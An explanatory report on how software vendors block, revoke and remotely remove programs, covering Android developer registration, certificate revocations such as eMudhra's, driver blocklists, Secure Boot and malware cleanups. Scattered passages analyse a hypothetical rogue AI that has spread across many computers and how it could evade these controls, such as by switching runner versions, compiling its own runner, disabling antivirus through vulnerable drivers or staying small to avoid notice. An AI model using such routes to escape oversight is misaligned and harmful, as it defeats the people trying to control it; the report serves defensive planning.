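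Everyone else can use an "advanced flow". The owner turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is pressuring her, and restarts the phone, which cuts off any scammer who is on a call or watching the screen. She must then wait 24 hours before confirming the change with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. She can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. If she later turns the setting off, the phone will block updates to her unregistered apps.

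Google designed the delay to defeat scammers who tell victims they must install something immediately to save their money. According to a Google post summarized by daily.dev, malware is 90 times more common among sideloaded apps than on Google Play. That is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but it doesn't show that identity checks will help much. Criminals can use stolen documents or pay someone else to register, though doing so for every new batch of malware would take time and money.

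#### The objections

In February 2026, 54 organizations signed Keep Android Open's letter *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), which asked Google to drop the rule. The signatories included the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, and the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing. They argued that Android's existing protections were sufficient and that registration would expose developers of politically sensitive apps. A developer who lost her Google account could lose every way of distributing her work.

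F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, can't make the volunteers who write its apps register with Google. It won't register the apps itself, because that would give it exclusive rights to distribute other people's work. In September 2025, F-Droid predicted that the rule would end the project. Google has since added the advanced flow, which will let people keep using F-Droid after they go through it once. The store will still lose many potential users who don't want to wait a day for their first app.

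Keep Android Open calls the advanced flow a trap door because it runs through Play services, so Google could tighten or remove it without an operating system update. This is a strong objection, since nothing technical stops Google from doing so. The Keep Android Open website also claims that the rule has "no opt-out", which is wrong as long as the flow exists.

EFF also sees a threat to competition. It noted that Google announced the rule while fighting a court order, won by the game company Epic, that barred it from punishing developers who used rival stores. Google has now begun distributing rival stores through Google Play (Liu and Gedlu, *Challengers Approach*, 2026). Once the rule covers every source, ordinary users of those stores will still be able to install only the apps on Google's register.

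Google could stop most people from installing or updating an app by striking it from the register, but copies already on phones would keep running unless Google also used Play Protect against them. The 54 organizations therefore slightly overstated the risk when they warned that the register would let Google "completely disable any app it wants to" throughout Android.

### Why ordinary Windows programs are harder to block

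On Windows, the nearest equivalent of Gatekeeper is Microsoft Defender SmartScreen. Swiftly Detecting's *How does Gatekeeper know if an executable is Notarized* also compares the two. When someone opens a program downloaded from the internet, SmartScreen checks its reputation with Microsoft. That reputation depends on whether the file is known to be harmful, how widely people have used it, and whether its signature belongs to a publisher with a good record.

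SmartScreen shows a warning for new or rare programs, which the owner of a home PC can usually dismiss by choosing "More info" and then "Run anyway". If SmartScreen can't reach Microsoft, it shows a warning that it couldn't check the program and lets the owner decide whether to run it. If a malware author changes one byte of a known malicious program, SmartScreen may no longer recognize it and may show only the milder warning for new or rare programs.

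Microsoft introduced a stricter tool, Smart App Control, with a Windows 11 update in 2022. It blocks programs that Microsoft's online service predicts are unsafe. When the service can't make a confident prediction, Smart App Control blocks the program unless it has a valid signature from a trusted issuer. The owner can't make an exception for one program without turning off the whole feature. Many people have turned it off, and on many other PCs it was never on.

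Companies can go further with App Control for Business. An administrator writes a policy listing the programs or signers a PC may accept, and Windows blocks everything else. The policy is stored on the PC, so it works offline. In principle Microsoft could put a similar policy on every home PC, but it would break a lot of software. Developers have written Windows programs for decades without asking Microsoft's permission, and many businesses depend on old unsigned programs whose makers no longer exist.

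Microsoft has less control over even signed Windows programs than Apple has over programs on the Mac. Developers of signed Windows programs mostly buy their certificates from commercial certificate authorities. Microsoft can tell PCs to distrust a certificate, but it has no equivalent of Developer ID, a single set of certificates that Apple issues itself and that most outside developers need.

### Blocking a program that runs an AI model

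People use programs called runners, such as llama.cpp and Ollama, to run open-weight models on their own computers for tasks like writing code or summarizing private documents. Runners are lawful and widely used. There is no reason for malware scanners to flag them or for their developers to avoid an identity check.

Suppose a rogue AI has copied itself onto 50,000 Macs, where it runs on an ordinary notarized copy of a popular runner. Apple could revoke the ticket for that version, but the AI could switch to last month's version, which has a different digest. Apple could then revoke the developer's certificate. That might stop every version signed with it, but it would also cut off the runner's legitimate users, just as Facebook's employees lost their lunch app when Apple revoked the company's certificate. Copies that were already open might keep running until someone closed them or restarted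 the Mac, because these checks mostly happen when a program starts.

The AI might also build its own runner by compiling llama.cpp, whose source code is public, on the Mac it already occupied. Gatekeeper mainly checks software from elsewhere, and by default a Mac will run a program compiled on it even if the program isn't notarized. Windows is even easier because it will run unsigned programs. On Android, the AI could install an unregistered runner from a connected computer using ADB, if the phone's owner had enabled that connection. An iPhone would be the hardest target because its kernel requires a signature that traces back to Apple.

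These checks don't cover the model itself, because a runner usually downloads it as data after installation. MacSync Stealer had to hide that it would download something after approval, which is normal for a runner. If the developer packed the model into the app, the app's signature would cover it, but would show only that nobody had changed the parameters since signing.

A vendor could require runners to load only models it had signed. Runners from its own store would probably comply, but a rogue AI could remove the check from a copy of the public code. To the operating system, the altered runner would look like a program reading numbers from a file and multiplying them, as games and video editors do. To enforce the rule, the vendor would need to stop the altered runner from starting. It can do this fairly reliably on an iPhone but not on a typical Windows PC.

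## Revoking certificates for websites, drivers and startup software

Vendors can also make devices reject certificate authorities, drivers and boot managers, which most owners never knowingly use. A certificate authority confirms that a bank's website really belongs to the bank, drivers let a computer operate its hardware, and a boot manager starts Windows. Revocations at deeper layers can stop more, but healthy machines they disable by mistake are harder to recover.

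### How quickly four companies blocked eMudhra's keys

On October 17, 2026, a researcher named Wayne sent several companies a message about a security problem at eMudhra. Wayne had signed it with the private keys of eight certificate authorities (CAs) belonging to eMudhra, according to Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Only eMudhra should have been able to make those signatures, so the message proved that someone else could use its private keys.

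eMudhra had generated the keys with almost no randomness. A program that makes keys starts from a random number. If a fault leaves it with only 1,000 possible starting numbers, an attacker can try them all, work out the public key that each one produces, and look for a match with the public key in the CA's certificate. The match also gives away the private key. eMudhra blamed "a script error" in a statement that Chris (2026), in *Sicherheitslücken*, quoted.

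Google received the report at 18:05 UTC, according to its *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). In *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Jackson told Mozilla's security forum that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 and had finished blocking the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Google blocked them in Chrome the same day. Apple followed on Monday and Microsoft on Tuesday.

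Mozilla and Google could act on a Saturday night because their browsers download a small list of revoked certificates separately from browser updates, so nobody had to update or restart anything. Apple listed each CA's two certificates separately. Google instead listed digests of the CAs' public keys, so one entry covered both of a CA's certificates and any others with the same key.

A response within three hours is fast, but the weak certificates had been public for about 18 months before anyone reported them, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. During that time, anyone who noticed the flaw could have impersonated a bank or an email provider.

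The blocks also didn't apply to a lot of software, because many programs carry their own list of trusted roots and don't check the vendor's blocklist, as with the Mac command-line tools that still accepted the bad certificates. Ubuntu Linux, the Go programming language and Electron, a framework for building desktop apps, all needed separate updates. On October 20, Jackson still listed the fix for Node.js, which runs many web servers, as pending.

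### What breaks when a vendor removes a root

Blocking the compromised CAs did little harm to anyone else. Removing the root above them would do more harm, because devices would reject every certificate that depended on that root, including those of websites whose CA had done nothing wrong. eMudhra initially estimated that about 30,000 certificates would need replacing, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

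On October 20, Mozilla removed the root from NSS, a code library whose list of trusted roots many other programs copy. Firefox didn't need the change because it already had the narrower block, but Mozilla wanted to protect people using those other programs. It accepted that some of them would lose access to certain servers until those servers got new certificates.

The compromised CAs also had a route through Sectigo to an older root. Apple tells Mac administrators how to delete that root from the file that command-line tools use. It warns that the tools might then fail to verify websites with valid certificates, and that a later macOS update could restore the root.

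On October 22, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the website certificate business. Google and others had been asking how the company handled its other keys, and Google didn't find the answers convincing. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) set out a compromise for eMudhra's one remaining root in Chrome. When a certificate authority issues a website certificate, a public log normally records it and returns a signed timestamp. From mid-November, Chrome would reject certificates under that root if their earliest timestamp was later than November 16, but keep accepting older ones. This stops eMudhra from issuing new certificates that Chrome accepts, without breaking websites that already have one.

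Microsoft was stricter than Google. In an update to its account of the incident, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would start removing the remaining ten eMudhra roots from Windows on November 16 and would end default trust for them in its Edge browser. These included the root that Google had treated more leniently. The website of a shop with an eMudhra certificate from September might therefore open normally in Chrome but produce a security warning in Edge.

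Edge checks for changes to its trusted roots every 10 hours and shortly after it starts. Windows devices automatically get changes to their own list of trusted roots from an address Microsoft runs. For PCs that can't reach that address, Microsoft published the October removals as a separate download on October 26 and included them in the monthly update on November 10. A disconnected PC whose administrator waited for the monthly update would have accepted the bad certificates for three weeks longer than a connected one.

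The damage seems to have been modest, at least at first. India's IT ministry described the effects on Indian websites and apps as brief and limited, according to EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026). The ministry said this on October 22, before Google and Microsoft had acted against the remaining roots.

This kind of revocation would do very little against a rogue AI. If the AI used a website to pass copies of itself around, a vendor could revoke the site's certificate, and browsers would then warn people away. But browsers check certificates to protect visitors from impostors. The AI could write a download program that skipped this check or accepted a certificate the AI had made itself.

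### Microsoft's list of vulnerable drivers

A driver with a genuine signature can still contain a serious bug, and attackers exploit this with a technique called "bring your own vulnerable driver". Ransomware that has gained administrator rights on a PC may still be unable to shut down the antivirus program, which Windows protects. In 2022, the BlackByte ransomware group got around this protection by installing an old driver from MSI Afterburner, a popular program for adjusting graphics cards. Windows loaded the driver because its signature was valid. The driver had a bug that let other programs write to the kernel's memory, and the ransomware used the bug to disable the antivirus.

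Revoking the driver maker's certificate could also disable its safe drivers. Microsoft usually avoids this by sending PCs a blocklist of vulnerable drivers. An entry can identify a single file by its hash or cover every version of a driver up to the last faulty one. If a certificate can no longer be trusted, an entry can cover everything signed with it. Windows checks each driver against the list before loading it, even offline, but a driver already running normally keeps running until the next restart.

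Microsoft turned the blocklist on by default with the 2022 update to Windows 11, though owners can turn it off on many PCs. New versions have generally come with major Windows releases, once or twice a year, with occasional additions in monthly updates. That is much slower than the few hours Mozilla needed for eMudhra. In 2022, the security researcher Will Dormann found that the list on Windows 10 PCs had not changed since 2019, and Microsoft had to fix how it delivered updates.

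Microsoft is cautious about blocking drivers mainly because of old hardware. For example, a dental practice might have an X-ray scanner that depends on a 2012 driver with a known flaw that nobody will fix because its maker has gone out of business. If Microsoft blocks the driver, the practice has to buy a new scanner even though the old one works. If a blocked driver operates the PC's disk, Windows might not start. Microsoft acknowledges that blocking drivers can make devices malfunction and occasionally crash Windows, and it doesn't promise that its blocklist includes every driver it knows to be vulnerable.

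In March 2025, Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, began flagging a driver called WinRing0. The driver had a known security flaw, but many small programs that control cooling fans and colored lights relied on it, and some of them stopped working. Their developers, often volunteers, couldn't easily replace the driver because getting a new one signed takes money and paperwork.

The graphics card driver is the most relevant one for stopping an AI. Many people run open-weight models on graphics cards because the cards do the arithmetic much faster than a PC's main processor. If Microsoft blocked the common graphics drivers, Windows would fall back on a basic one that can show a desktop but can't run a model on the card. A small model could still run on the main processor at a fraction of the speed. The block would also stop people from using their cards for games, video editing or medical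 imaging, so it's hard to imagine Microsoft doing this except in an extreme emergency.

Microsoft's existing driver blocklist is probably more useful for protecting its other tools. A rogue AI with administrator rights could use a vulnerable driver to disable Defender, as BlackByte's ransomware did with antivirus programs. Each driver Microsoft blocks removes one way to do this.

### Secure Boot's list of forbidden software

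Secure Boot, the signature check that most PCs make at startup, has a list of forbidden software called the dbx. The list can contain digests of individual programs or whole certificates. Microsoft adds to it by signing new entries and sending them through Windows Update. Windows passes the entries to the firmware, which checks Microsoft's signature against a key it already holds and saves them in permanent memory. From the next restart, the firmware refuses to run anything the list forbids, even if its signature is otherwise valid.

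That memory typically has only about 32 kilobytes for forbidden entries. In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in a program that starts most Linux systems. Blocking the vulnerable copies took 150 digests and three certificates, which used up about a third of the space. A few more incidents like that could have filled it, so Linux developers and Microsoft introduced a system based on version numbers. A single short entry can now block every copy of a Linux boot program below, say, version 4.

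Microsoft used that system in August 2024 to block old Linux boot programs. It meant to skip PCs that had both Windows and Linux installed, but failed to recognize some of them. When their owners tried to start Linux, they saw the message "Something has gone seriously wrong". Many had to turn off Secure Boot before they could start Linux again.

Revoking old versions of Windows' own boot manager is even more delicate. In January 2022, Microsoft fixed a flaw that let attackers get around Secure Boot, but PCs continued to accept the older, vulnerable boot managers because Microsoft had signed them. Malware called BlackLotus installed an old boot manager on fully updated PCs and used the flaw to run before Windows and its antivirus tools started.

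There were too many vulnerable boot managers to list one by one. Microsoft released a limited set of blocks in May 2023, and in April 2024 it offered a way to forbid the 2011 certificate under which all the vulnerable boot managers were signed. Nearly every Windows PC was still starting up with a boot manager signed under that certificate, so the steps had to happen in order. The PC first had to accept a new certificate from 2023, then install a boot manager signed under it, and only then add the 2011 certificate to the forbidden list. A PC that took the last step too early would be unable to start Windows.

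Even when the revocation goes smoothly, old recovery disks and USB drives stop working unless the owner updates them. Reformatting the disk doesn't undo the change, because the revocation list is stored in the firmware. The revocation was a known remedy for malware already in use, but Microsoft judged it too risky to apply to everyone at once. It left the revocation off by default and gave companies instructions for testing it.

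Phones have a similar protection, usually a counter. The phone stores the lowest version number it will accept and refuses to start anything older. In 2022, Google's update to Android 13 raised the counter for the boot loader on Pixel 6 phones, so they could no longer go back to the vulnerable boot loaders from Android 12.

### The 2011 certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates were valid for about 15 years. Two expired in June 2026. One authorized changes to the allowed and forbidden lists, and the other covered boot programs from other companies, including those for Linux. The third, which Microsoft used to sign Windows itself, expired on October 19, according to Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing*.

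Expiry is much weaker than revocation. A PC's firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature at startup, partly because the clock may be wrong if the small battery on the circuit board has died. So a PC that has only the 2011 certificates still starts after they expire, and it can still get ordinary monthly Windows updates. To make it refuse software signed under those certificates, Microsoft would have to put them on the forbidden list.

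A PC without Microsoft's 2023 certificates still works, but its firmware rejects new boot managers and new additions to the forbidden list because Microsoft signs both under those certificates. Microsoft therefore loses some of its control over the PC. If someone discovers another flaw like the one behind BlackLotus, Microsoft won't be able to fix it on that PC or block the vulnerable software.

Expiry can also disrupt programs that run after startup. Some check for a particular certificate name or number before trusting a file from Microsoft. Microsoft warned developers that these programs might fail when it changed certificates, even though Windows would still accept the files as valid.

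Microsoft delivered the replacement certificates mainly through monthly Windows updates, in stages, starting with PC models on which earlier installations had gone well. Manufacturers had to help, because the firmware accepts a new key for changing its lists only if the manufacturer has signed the key. Some older PCs needed a firmware update first. Most PCs built since 2024 came with the new certificates already installed.

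The PCs most likely to have missed the new certificates are those running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports, those that rarely go online, and those whose manufacturers never supplied a signature or a needed firmware update. If even 1 percent of Windows devices missed the certificates, that would be at least 16 million machines, based on Satya Nadella's April 2026 figure of more than 1.6 billion active devices.

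### Why mistakes at deeper layers cost more

On April 30, 2026, an update caused Microsoft Defender to mistake two root certificates from DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, for malware. Defender removed them from the list of trusted roots on affected PCs, which threatened to disrupt website connections and checks on signed programs, according to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* (2026).

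Criminals had obtained code-signing certificates from DigiCert, which revoked 60 of them. Microsoft added detections to protect its customers quickly, but these wrongly flagged DigiCert root certificates, a much broader target than it had intended. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* reported that some organizations took the alerts for real infections and completely rebuilt their systems. In *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, Hanspal (2026) told DigiCert's customers that Microsoft had confirmed the error and sent out a corrected update.

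Microsoft could repair this mistake remotely because the PCs still started and could still download updates. Vendors can also fix most bad website blocks remotely, often within hours, and the owner can try another browser in the meantime. A PC with a wrongly blocked driver can usually download a corrected list too, unless the driver was for its disk or network connection. But a PC whose firmware blocks its own boot manager can't start Windows to download anything. Somebody has to go to each machine and either change the firmware settings or start it from a repaired USB drive. If this takes 15 minutes per machine, a company with 10,000 PCs needs 2,500 hours of work to fix them all.

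This limits what Microsoft could do with Secure Boot against a rogue AI. If the AI had installed its own boot program to survive a reinstallation of Windows, Microsoft could put that program on the forbidden list without affecting healthy PCs. But an AI that ran as an ordinary program would start after the same boot manager as every other program. To stop it with Secure Boot, Microsoft would have to prevent the whole PC from starting, and even that would have no effect until the next restart.

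## Removing malware and other software already installed

A malware scanner is more selective than Secure Boot because it can stop one program on a running machine and delete that program's files without affecting anything else. Windows PCs, Macs and most Android phones come with a scanner, and the vendor decides what it deletes.

### From a sample to a deletion

Suppose the password-stealing flashlight app is on a million phones. Before the vendor can delete it, somebody has to notice what it does and get the vendor a copy, known as a sample. An analyst studies the sample and writes a detection rule. A rule that matches only the app's digest is easy to get around, so a better rule matches something harder to change, such as the routine that copies the passwords.

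The vendor then tests the rule on a large collection of harmless software. A rule that wrongly matched something on one PC in 10,000 would damage 160,000 of the 1.6 billion active Windows devices. Microsoft made this kind of mistake in April 2026, when Defender removed DigiCert's root certificates from healthy PCs.

Next, the vendor sends the rule to phones. Each phone that gets it scans its apps, deletes any that match and reports the result. But some phones never get the rule, because they are offline or their owners have turned the scanner off. Others have a newer version of the app that the rule doesn't match. Sometimes the deletion fails, or a second program that the analyst never saw reinstalls the app.

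Suppose an app is on a million phones. If 90 percent of them receive the removal rule, the rule matches the app on 95 percent of those, and deletion works on 98 percent of the matches, the vendor cleans about 838,000 phones and misses 162,000. Its reports would still show a 98 percent success rate, because phones that never received the rule or found no match don't report a failure. This is a good result for a flashlight app, but if the program could spread by itself, the 162,000 phones could reinfect the others.

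### Google's removals from Android phones

Google announced its first remote removal on June 23, 2010. *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature* (Cannings, 2010) explained that a security researcher had put two free apps in Android Market, later Google Play. The apps misrepresented what they did so that people would download them, but they were harmless and couldn't read private data. Most people had already uninstalled them. After the researcher withdrew them from the store, Google deleted the remaining copies "to complete the cleanup".

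The researcher, Jon Oberheide, later explained that each phone kept a connection open to Google's servers, which Google used to send a message naming the app to delete. He found that a similar message could make a phone install an app.

Google's next announced removal, in March 2011, dealt with real malware. A Reddit user had discovered apps in Android Market that exploited a flaw to take control of phones. Weintraub (2011) reported in *Google to throw the kill switch on malicious apps* that Google removed the apps from the store within minutes of hearing about them. The website Android Police estimated that people had downloaded them at least 50,000 times by then. Android 2.2.2 had fixed the flaw months earlier, but very few phones had received it.

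Google deleted the apps remotely, but deleting them couldn't reverse what they had already done to the phones. So it also installed a program called Android Market Security Tool March 2011, which undid the exploit, and emailed the affected owners. The owners didn't have to do anything, and Weintraub noted that they could prevent the removal only by staying out of range of a data network. The underlying flaw remained until the phone makers sent out a fix.

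Google now removes apps through Play Protect, including apps from outside its store. When Play Protect deletes an app automatically, it notifies the owner afterwards. Google reported that in 2025 Play Protect scanned more than 350 billion apps a day. That is over 100 for each active Android device and must include many repeat scans of the same apps. Play Protect also identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play that year. Neither the scan count nor the malicious app count shows how many installed copies Google deleted or how many it missed.

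### Apple's cleanup tools on the Mac

In 2019, the video-call company Zoom was installing a small web server on Macs so that people could join a call with one click. The server stayed on the Mac after the owner deleted Zoom and could reinstall the app. On July 8, the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh revealed that a malicious website could use the server to put a visitor into a video call with the camera on.

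Zoom released an update that removed the server, but people who had already deleted Zoom had no app left to update. Apple could still reach their Macs through its Malware Removal Tool (MRT). On July 10, it released a version of MRT that deleted the server, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Inside XProtect Remediator, and how it could save us from disaster* (2025). Apple did this without notifying owners or asking for their approval. The server was part of a popular product from a legitimate company, not malware. It was also unusually easy to target, because Leitschuh had published exactly what it was and where to find it.

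Apple replaced MRT with XProtect Remediator in 2022. The Eclectic Light Company's *What malware can macOS remove?* (2024) explains that XProtect Remediator searches a Mac for malware that is already there and tries to remove it. Most of its scanning modules each target a single family of malware. The Eclectic Light Company's *Malware detection and remediation by XProtect Remediator* (2023) lists the first modules, including those for Adload, which downloads unwanted advertising software, and Genieo, which hijacks web browsers. Macs also have an older tool, XProtect, which checks programs for known malware when they try to run.

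The Remediator scans in the background and doesn't alert the owner, even when it deletes something. Since macOS 13, other security programs have been able to see its results. Apple documents almost nothing about the tool, so most public knowledge of it comes from researchers who have reverse-engineered it. Apple's malware protection has also made mistakes. In May 2024, according to The Eclectic Light Company, it "devoured" parts of Xcode, Apple's program for writing apps.

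### Whether Apple has deleted apps from iPhones

There is no known case of Apple remotely deleting an App Store app from customers' iPhones. It has had the ability since at least August 2008, when Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, confirmed it to the *Wall Street Journal*. Apple could have used it without an announcement, but someone would probably have noticed an app disappearing from thousands of phones.

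However, Apple has disabled apps on iPhones without deleting them. In 2019, it revoked Facebook's enterprise certificate, which stopped Facebook's private apps from opening on phones that already had them. In the European Union, Apple can also stop an installed app from a rival store from opening if it later finds that the app contains malware. Apple has publicly used remote removal on iPhones at least once if disabling an app counts as removal.

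Apple usually deals with App Store apps by delisting them, and it publishes annual figures on these removals, most recently in its *2025 App Store Transparency Report* (2026). When Apple suspects a spyware attack on a particular iPhone, it warns the owner. As of August 2026, people in 110 countries had recently received such warnings, according to Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). An owner who is warned can get expert help but still has to deal with the spyware.

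### Microsoft and the Sefnit botnet

The Malicious Software Removal Tool, one of Microsoft's two main removal tools for home PCs, usually comes with the monthly Windows updates, runs once and looks for a limited set of common malware. Between January 2005 and June 2006, it removed 16 million pieces of malware from 5.7 million computers, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sounds Malware Alarm*. Microsoft still releases new versions, and its download page, *Windows Malicious Software Removal Tool 64-bit* (2026), lists one from May 12, 2026. Microsoft warns that cleaning infected files can cause data loss and that some removals need a restart or manual steps.

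Defender runs all the time and can get new rules much faster. During one outbreak, when Defender's emergency update feature was still in preview, Microsoft began sending protection to PCs within 15 minutes of identifying the attack.

Microsoft's best-documented cleanup began in 2013 and targeted Sefnit, malware that used infected PCs to mine bitcoin and fake clicks on advertisements. These PCs formed a botnet, a group of computers that criminals control remotely. To hide their commands, the criminals had Sefnit install Tor, a legitimate program for anonymous communication. According to O'Neill's *Microsoft’s secret battle against the Tor botnet*, about 4 million infected computers began using Tor in August 2013. The number of Tor users jumped from about 1 million to 5.5 million.

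Microsoft's scanners could remove Sefnit, but at first they left Tor running on the cleaned PCs. The leftover copy was dangerous because it was an old version with security flaws and nobody was updating it. Microsoft couldn't target every copy of Tor, since many people had installed it on purpose. But Sefnit put Tor in an unusual folder and set it up as a service, a program that Windows starts automatically. Microsoft asked the Tor Project whether an ordinary user might have the same setup. Andrew Lewman, Tor's executive director, recalled the answer as "very, very unlikely".

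On October 27, Microsoft changed its antivirus rules to remove the Tor service that Sefnit had added, and on November 12 it added the same rule to its monthly removal tool. Readers quoted these dates from Microsoft's account in the comments on Slashdot's *Microsoft Remotely Deleted Tor From Windows Machines To Stop Botnet* (2014). That headline was wrong, because Microsoft later clarified that it had removed the service but left Tor's files in place, according to a correction in CoinDesk's *Microsoft Destroys Bitcoin Mining Botnet Sefnit* (2014).

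O'Neill credits Microsoft with cutting the number of Tor users by two million by October. That would have left about 2.5 million more users than before the outbreak. If so, most of the drop came before the October 27 rule, so the drop isn't evidence of how well the rule worked. In January 2014, Microsoft estimated that about two million machines still needed cleaning. Many of them probably didn't have Microsoft's antivirus program, which Windows 7 owners had to install themselves. Windows 10 and 11 include Defender, so Microsoft would reach a larger share of PCs today.

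A vendor could use a similar approach against a rogue AI that ran on a popular open-source runner. The runner would be the equivalent of Tor, and the vendor would look for something that only the AI's copies shared, such as an unusual folder or a particular startup entry. Sefnit used the same folder on millions of PCs, but an AI that expected a search could choose a different one each time. A rule could also match long stretches of the model's parameters, so changing one number would no longer evade it. But the same rule would match the files of everyone who had lawfully downloaded that model, and a slight change to all the parameters could still defeat it.

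### Police removals through seized servers

Police have removed malware from computers without a vendor's scanner by taking over the server that controls the malware and using it to send the malware a command to delete itself.

In January 2021, police from several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware, including ransomware. US authorities estimated that it had infected more than 1.6 million computers. Infected PCs regularly downloaded updates from these servers, so Germany's federal police replaced the next update with a file of their own. The file cut the criminals off from the PCs immediately and uninstalled Emotet on April 25, 2021. It didn't remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

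PlugX, spyware that US authorities attributed to hackers working for the Chinese government, had a built-in command to delete itself. The French security company Sekoia gained control of an internet address that PlugX contacted for instructions, and found the command. After testing the command and obtaining warrants, the FBI sent it to infected computers in the United States. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks. PlugX also spreads on USB drives, so an infected drive could reinfect a cleaned computer.

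This method largely avoids false alarms, because a computer that contacts the seized server for commands almost certainly has the malware. It also reaches computers whose owners have turned off their antivirus. But it works only if the malware has a server that police can seize and runs commands from whoever controls that server. A rogue AI running entirely on the computers it had infected might not need a central server, and even if it used one, it could ignore a command to delete itself.

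Cleanup is harder when nobody can send such an order. In March 2020, Microsoft and partners in 35 countries took legal and technical steps against Necurs, a botnet that had infected more than nine million computers. The steps were meant to cut the criminals off from their servers. Microsoft still needed internet providers and national security response teams to help find the infected computers and get them cleaned.

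### Six months of spyware in the App Store

Removal can't begin until someone recognizes a program as harmful. On April 2, 2026, spyware appeared in Apple's App Store as MySupport, an iPhone app that offered to check mobile coverage and call quality in Italy. *UltraMob* (2026), by the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, linked the app to Robco, an Italian surveillance company. The group named the spyware UltraMob and also found an Android version.

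Once active, the iPhone version could record through the microphone, track the phone's location and copy contacts, photos and videos. It got permission for much of this through features that seemed legitimate. For example, a "call quality" test asked people to repeat numbers aloud, which gave the app a reason to request microphone access.

The spyware stayed inactive until the target ran a separate shortcut and entered a "Pro" code, so an Apple reviewer who tried the app would have seen only a coverage tool. The store's history lists 11 versions between April 2 and September 30, and Apple missed the spyware when reviewing each one.

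*Spyware From an Italian Surveillance Firm Sat on Apple’s App Store* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the researchers contacted Apple on October 1 and that Apple removed the app from the store on October 7. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *For months, malware stayed on Apple’s App Store* dates the removal to the end of September, but the researchers' timeline is more specific. By that timeline, the app had been in the store for 182 days before the researchers contacted Apple, and it stayed for another six. Removing it within an hour of their report would have shortened its time in the store by only about 3 percent.

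The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that MySupport had fewer than 5,000 downloads. Spyware with few users is harder to find because fewer people can notice something odd and send in a sample. People noticed Sefnit, by contrast, because it multiplied the number of Tor users. A rogue AI that used a few thousand computers lightly might be closer to UltraMob than to Sefnit in how hard it is to find.

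Outsiders can't tell how often Apple misses such apps. Apple reported reviewing more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejecting over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features, but those figures cover only what it caught (Heer, 2026, *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple’s App Store for Months*). *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) adds that when Apple belatedly removes a scam app, it doesn't report how many people had downloaded it. Tsai suspects many more apps like MySupport exist, since researchers keep finding bad apps after checking only a small part of the store.

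Once a vendor has a sample of malware, it can often find related apps quickly. In February 2025, the security company Kaspersky reported that some App Store apps searched people's screenshots for the recovery phrases to their cryptocurrency wallets. Apple removed 11 apps and found that they shared code with 89 others it had previously rejected or removed, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removed Apps Infested With Screen Reading Malware* (2025). Apple could apparently compare the code easily, but it hadn't done so when it approved the 11 apps.

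Even a program that a vendor can examine may look harmless for years. Microsoft's *Rotbrow* describes one of the programs that had spread Sefnit. Rotbrow had existed since 2011, but Microsoft did not see it do anything malicious until 2013.

Operating system updates can help against malware that nobody has found yet. The last version of MySupport tried to read WhatsApp chats through a flaw that Apple had fixed in August. This part of the spyware didn't work on fully updated iPhones, even though Apple didn't yet know that the app was malicious.

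### Malware that can disable the scanner

A scanner needs greater privileges than a program to remove it reliably. Windows gives Defender greater privileges than ordinary programs, so Defender can delete them. A program that gets into the kernel, as the BlackByte ransomware did, can interfere with Defender or hide its own files.

Malware can also act as if it were the device's owner. The Android version of UltraMob abused accessibility services, which let an app read the screen and press buttons for people with disabilities. It used them to give itself more permissions, turn off Play Protect and block attempts to uninstall it. Play Protect has deeper access to the phone than an ordinary app, but the spyware could still switch it off by pressing the same buttons Google provides for owners.

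If malware has taken over the operating system, a scanner running inside that system may not detect it. It is safer to erase the device and reinstall its software from a source the malware couldn't change. For example, an owner can connect an iPhone to a clean computer and restore it with a fresh copy of iOS. The phone's Boot ROM, which malware can't rewrite, starts the chain of checks on the new software. Restoring the phone this way would normally remove even spyware that had controlled the kernel.

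On a PC, the owner can start from a USB drive made on a clean computer, wipe the disk and reinstall Windows. This erases everything on the disk, including any model and the software that runs it. But malware in the PC's firmware can survive and infect the new system, so the owner may also need to replace the firmware or the circuit board. The owner can recover their files only from a backup, and restoring them carelessly can bring back the malware.

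Reinstalling is also much slower than sending out a detection rule. An employer can remotely erase phones it manages, but on most privately owned PCs somebody has to reinstall by hand. At an hour each, 50,000 computers would take 50,000 hours of work. The owners would also first have to know that their machines were infected.

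## Which devices the vendors can reach, and how quickly

Microsoft can deliver a new malware rule to a connected PC within minutes, but a new version of Android takes more than a year to reach a quarter of Android devices. Some devices get neither rules nor updates. A device is *reachable* if it is online, still supported and set up to accept the vendor's commands. A vendor may be able to use one power on a device but not another. For example, Google no longer provides system fixes for phones running Android 11, but it can still delete apps from them through Play Protect.

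### How fast new versions spread

Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, 2026. In a poll of nearly 3,000 people, more than 75 percent of those with a compatible iPhone had installed it within about two days (IT之家, *苹果iOS 27正式版更新投票结果出炉，超8成用户很满意*, 2026). People who vote in a technology site's poll about iOS are probably much keener on updates than most. TelemetryDeck, which collects statistics from apps that contain its code, found iOS 27 on 60.7 percent of iPhones on December 3 (Vaculík, *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*, 2026).

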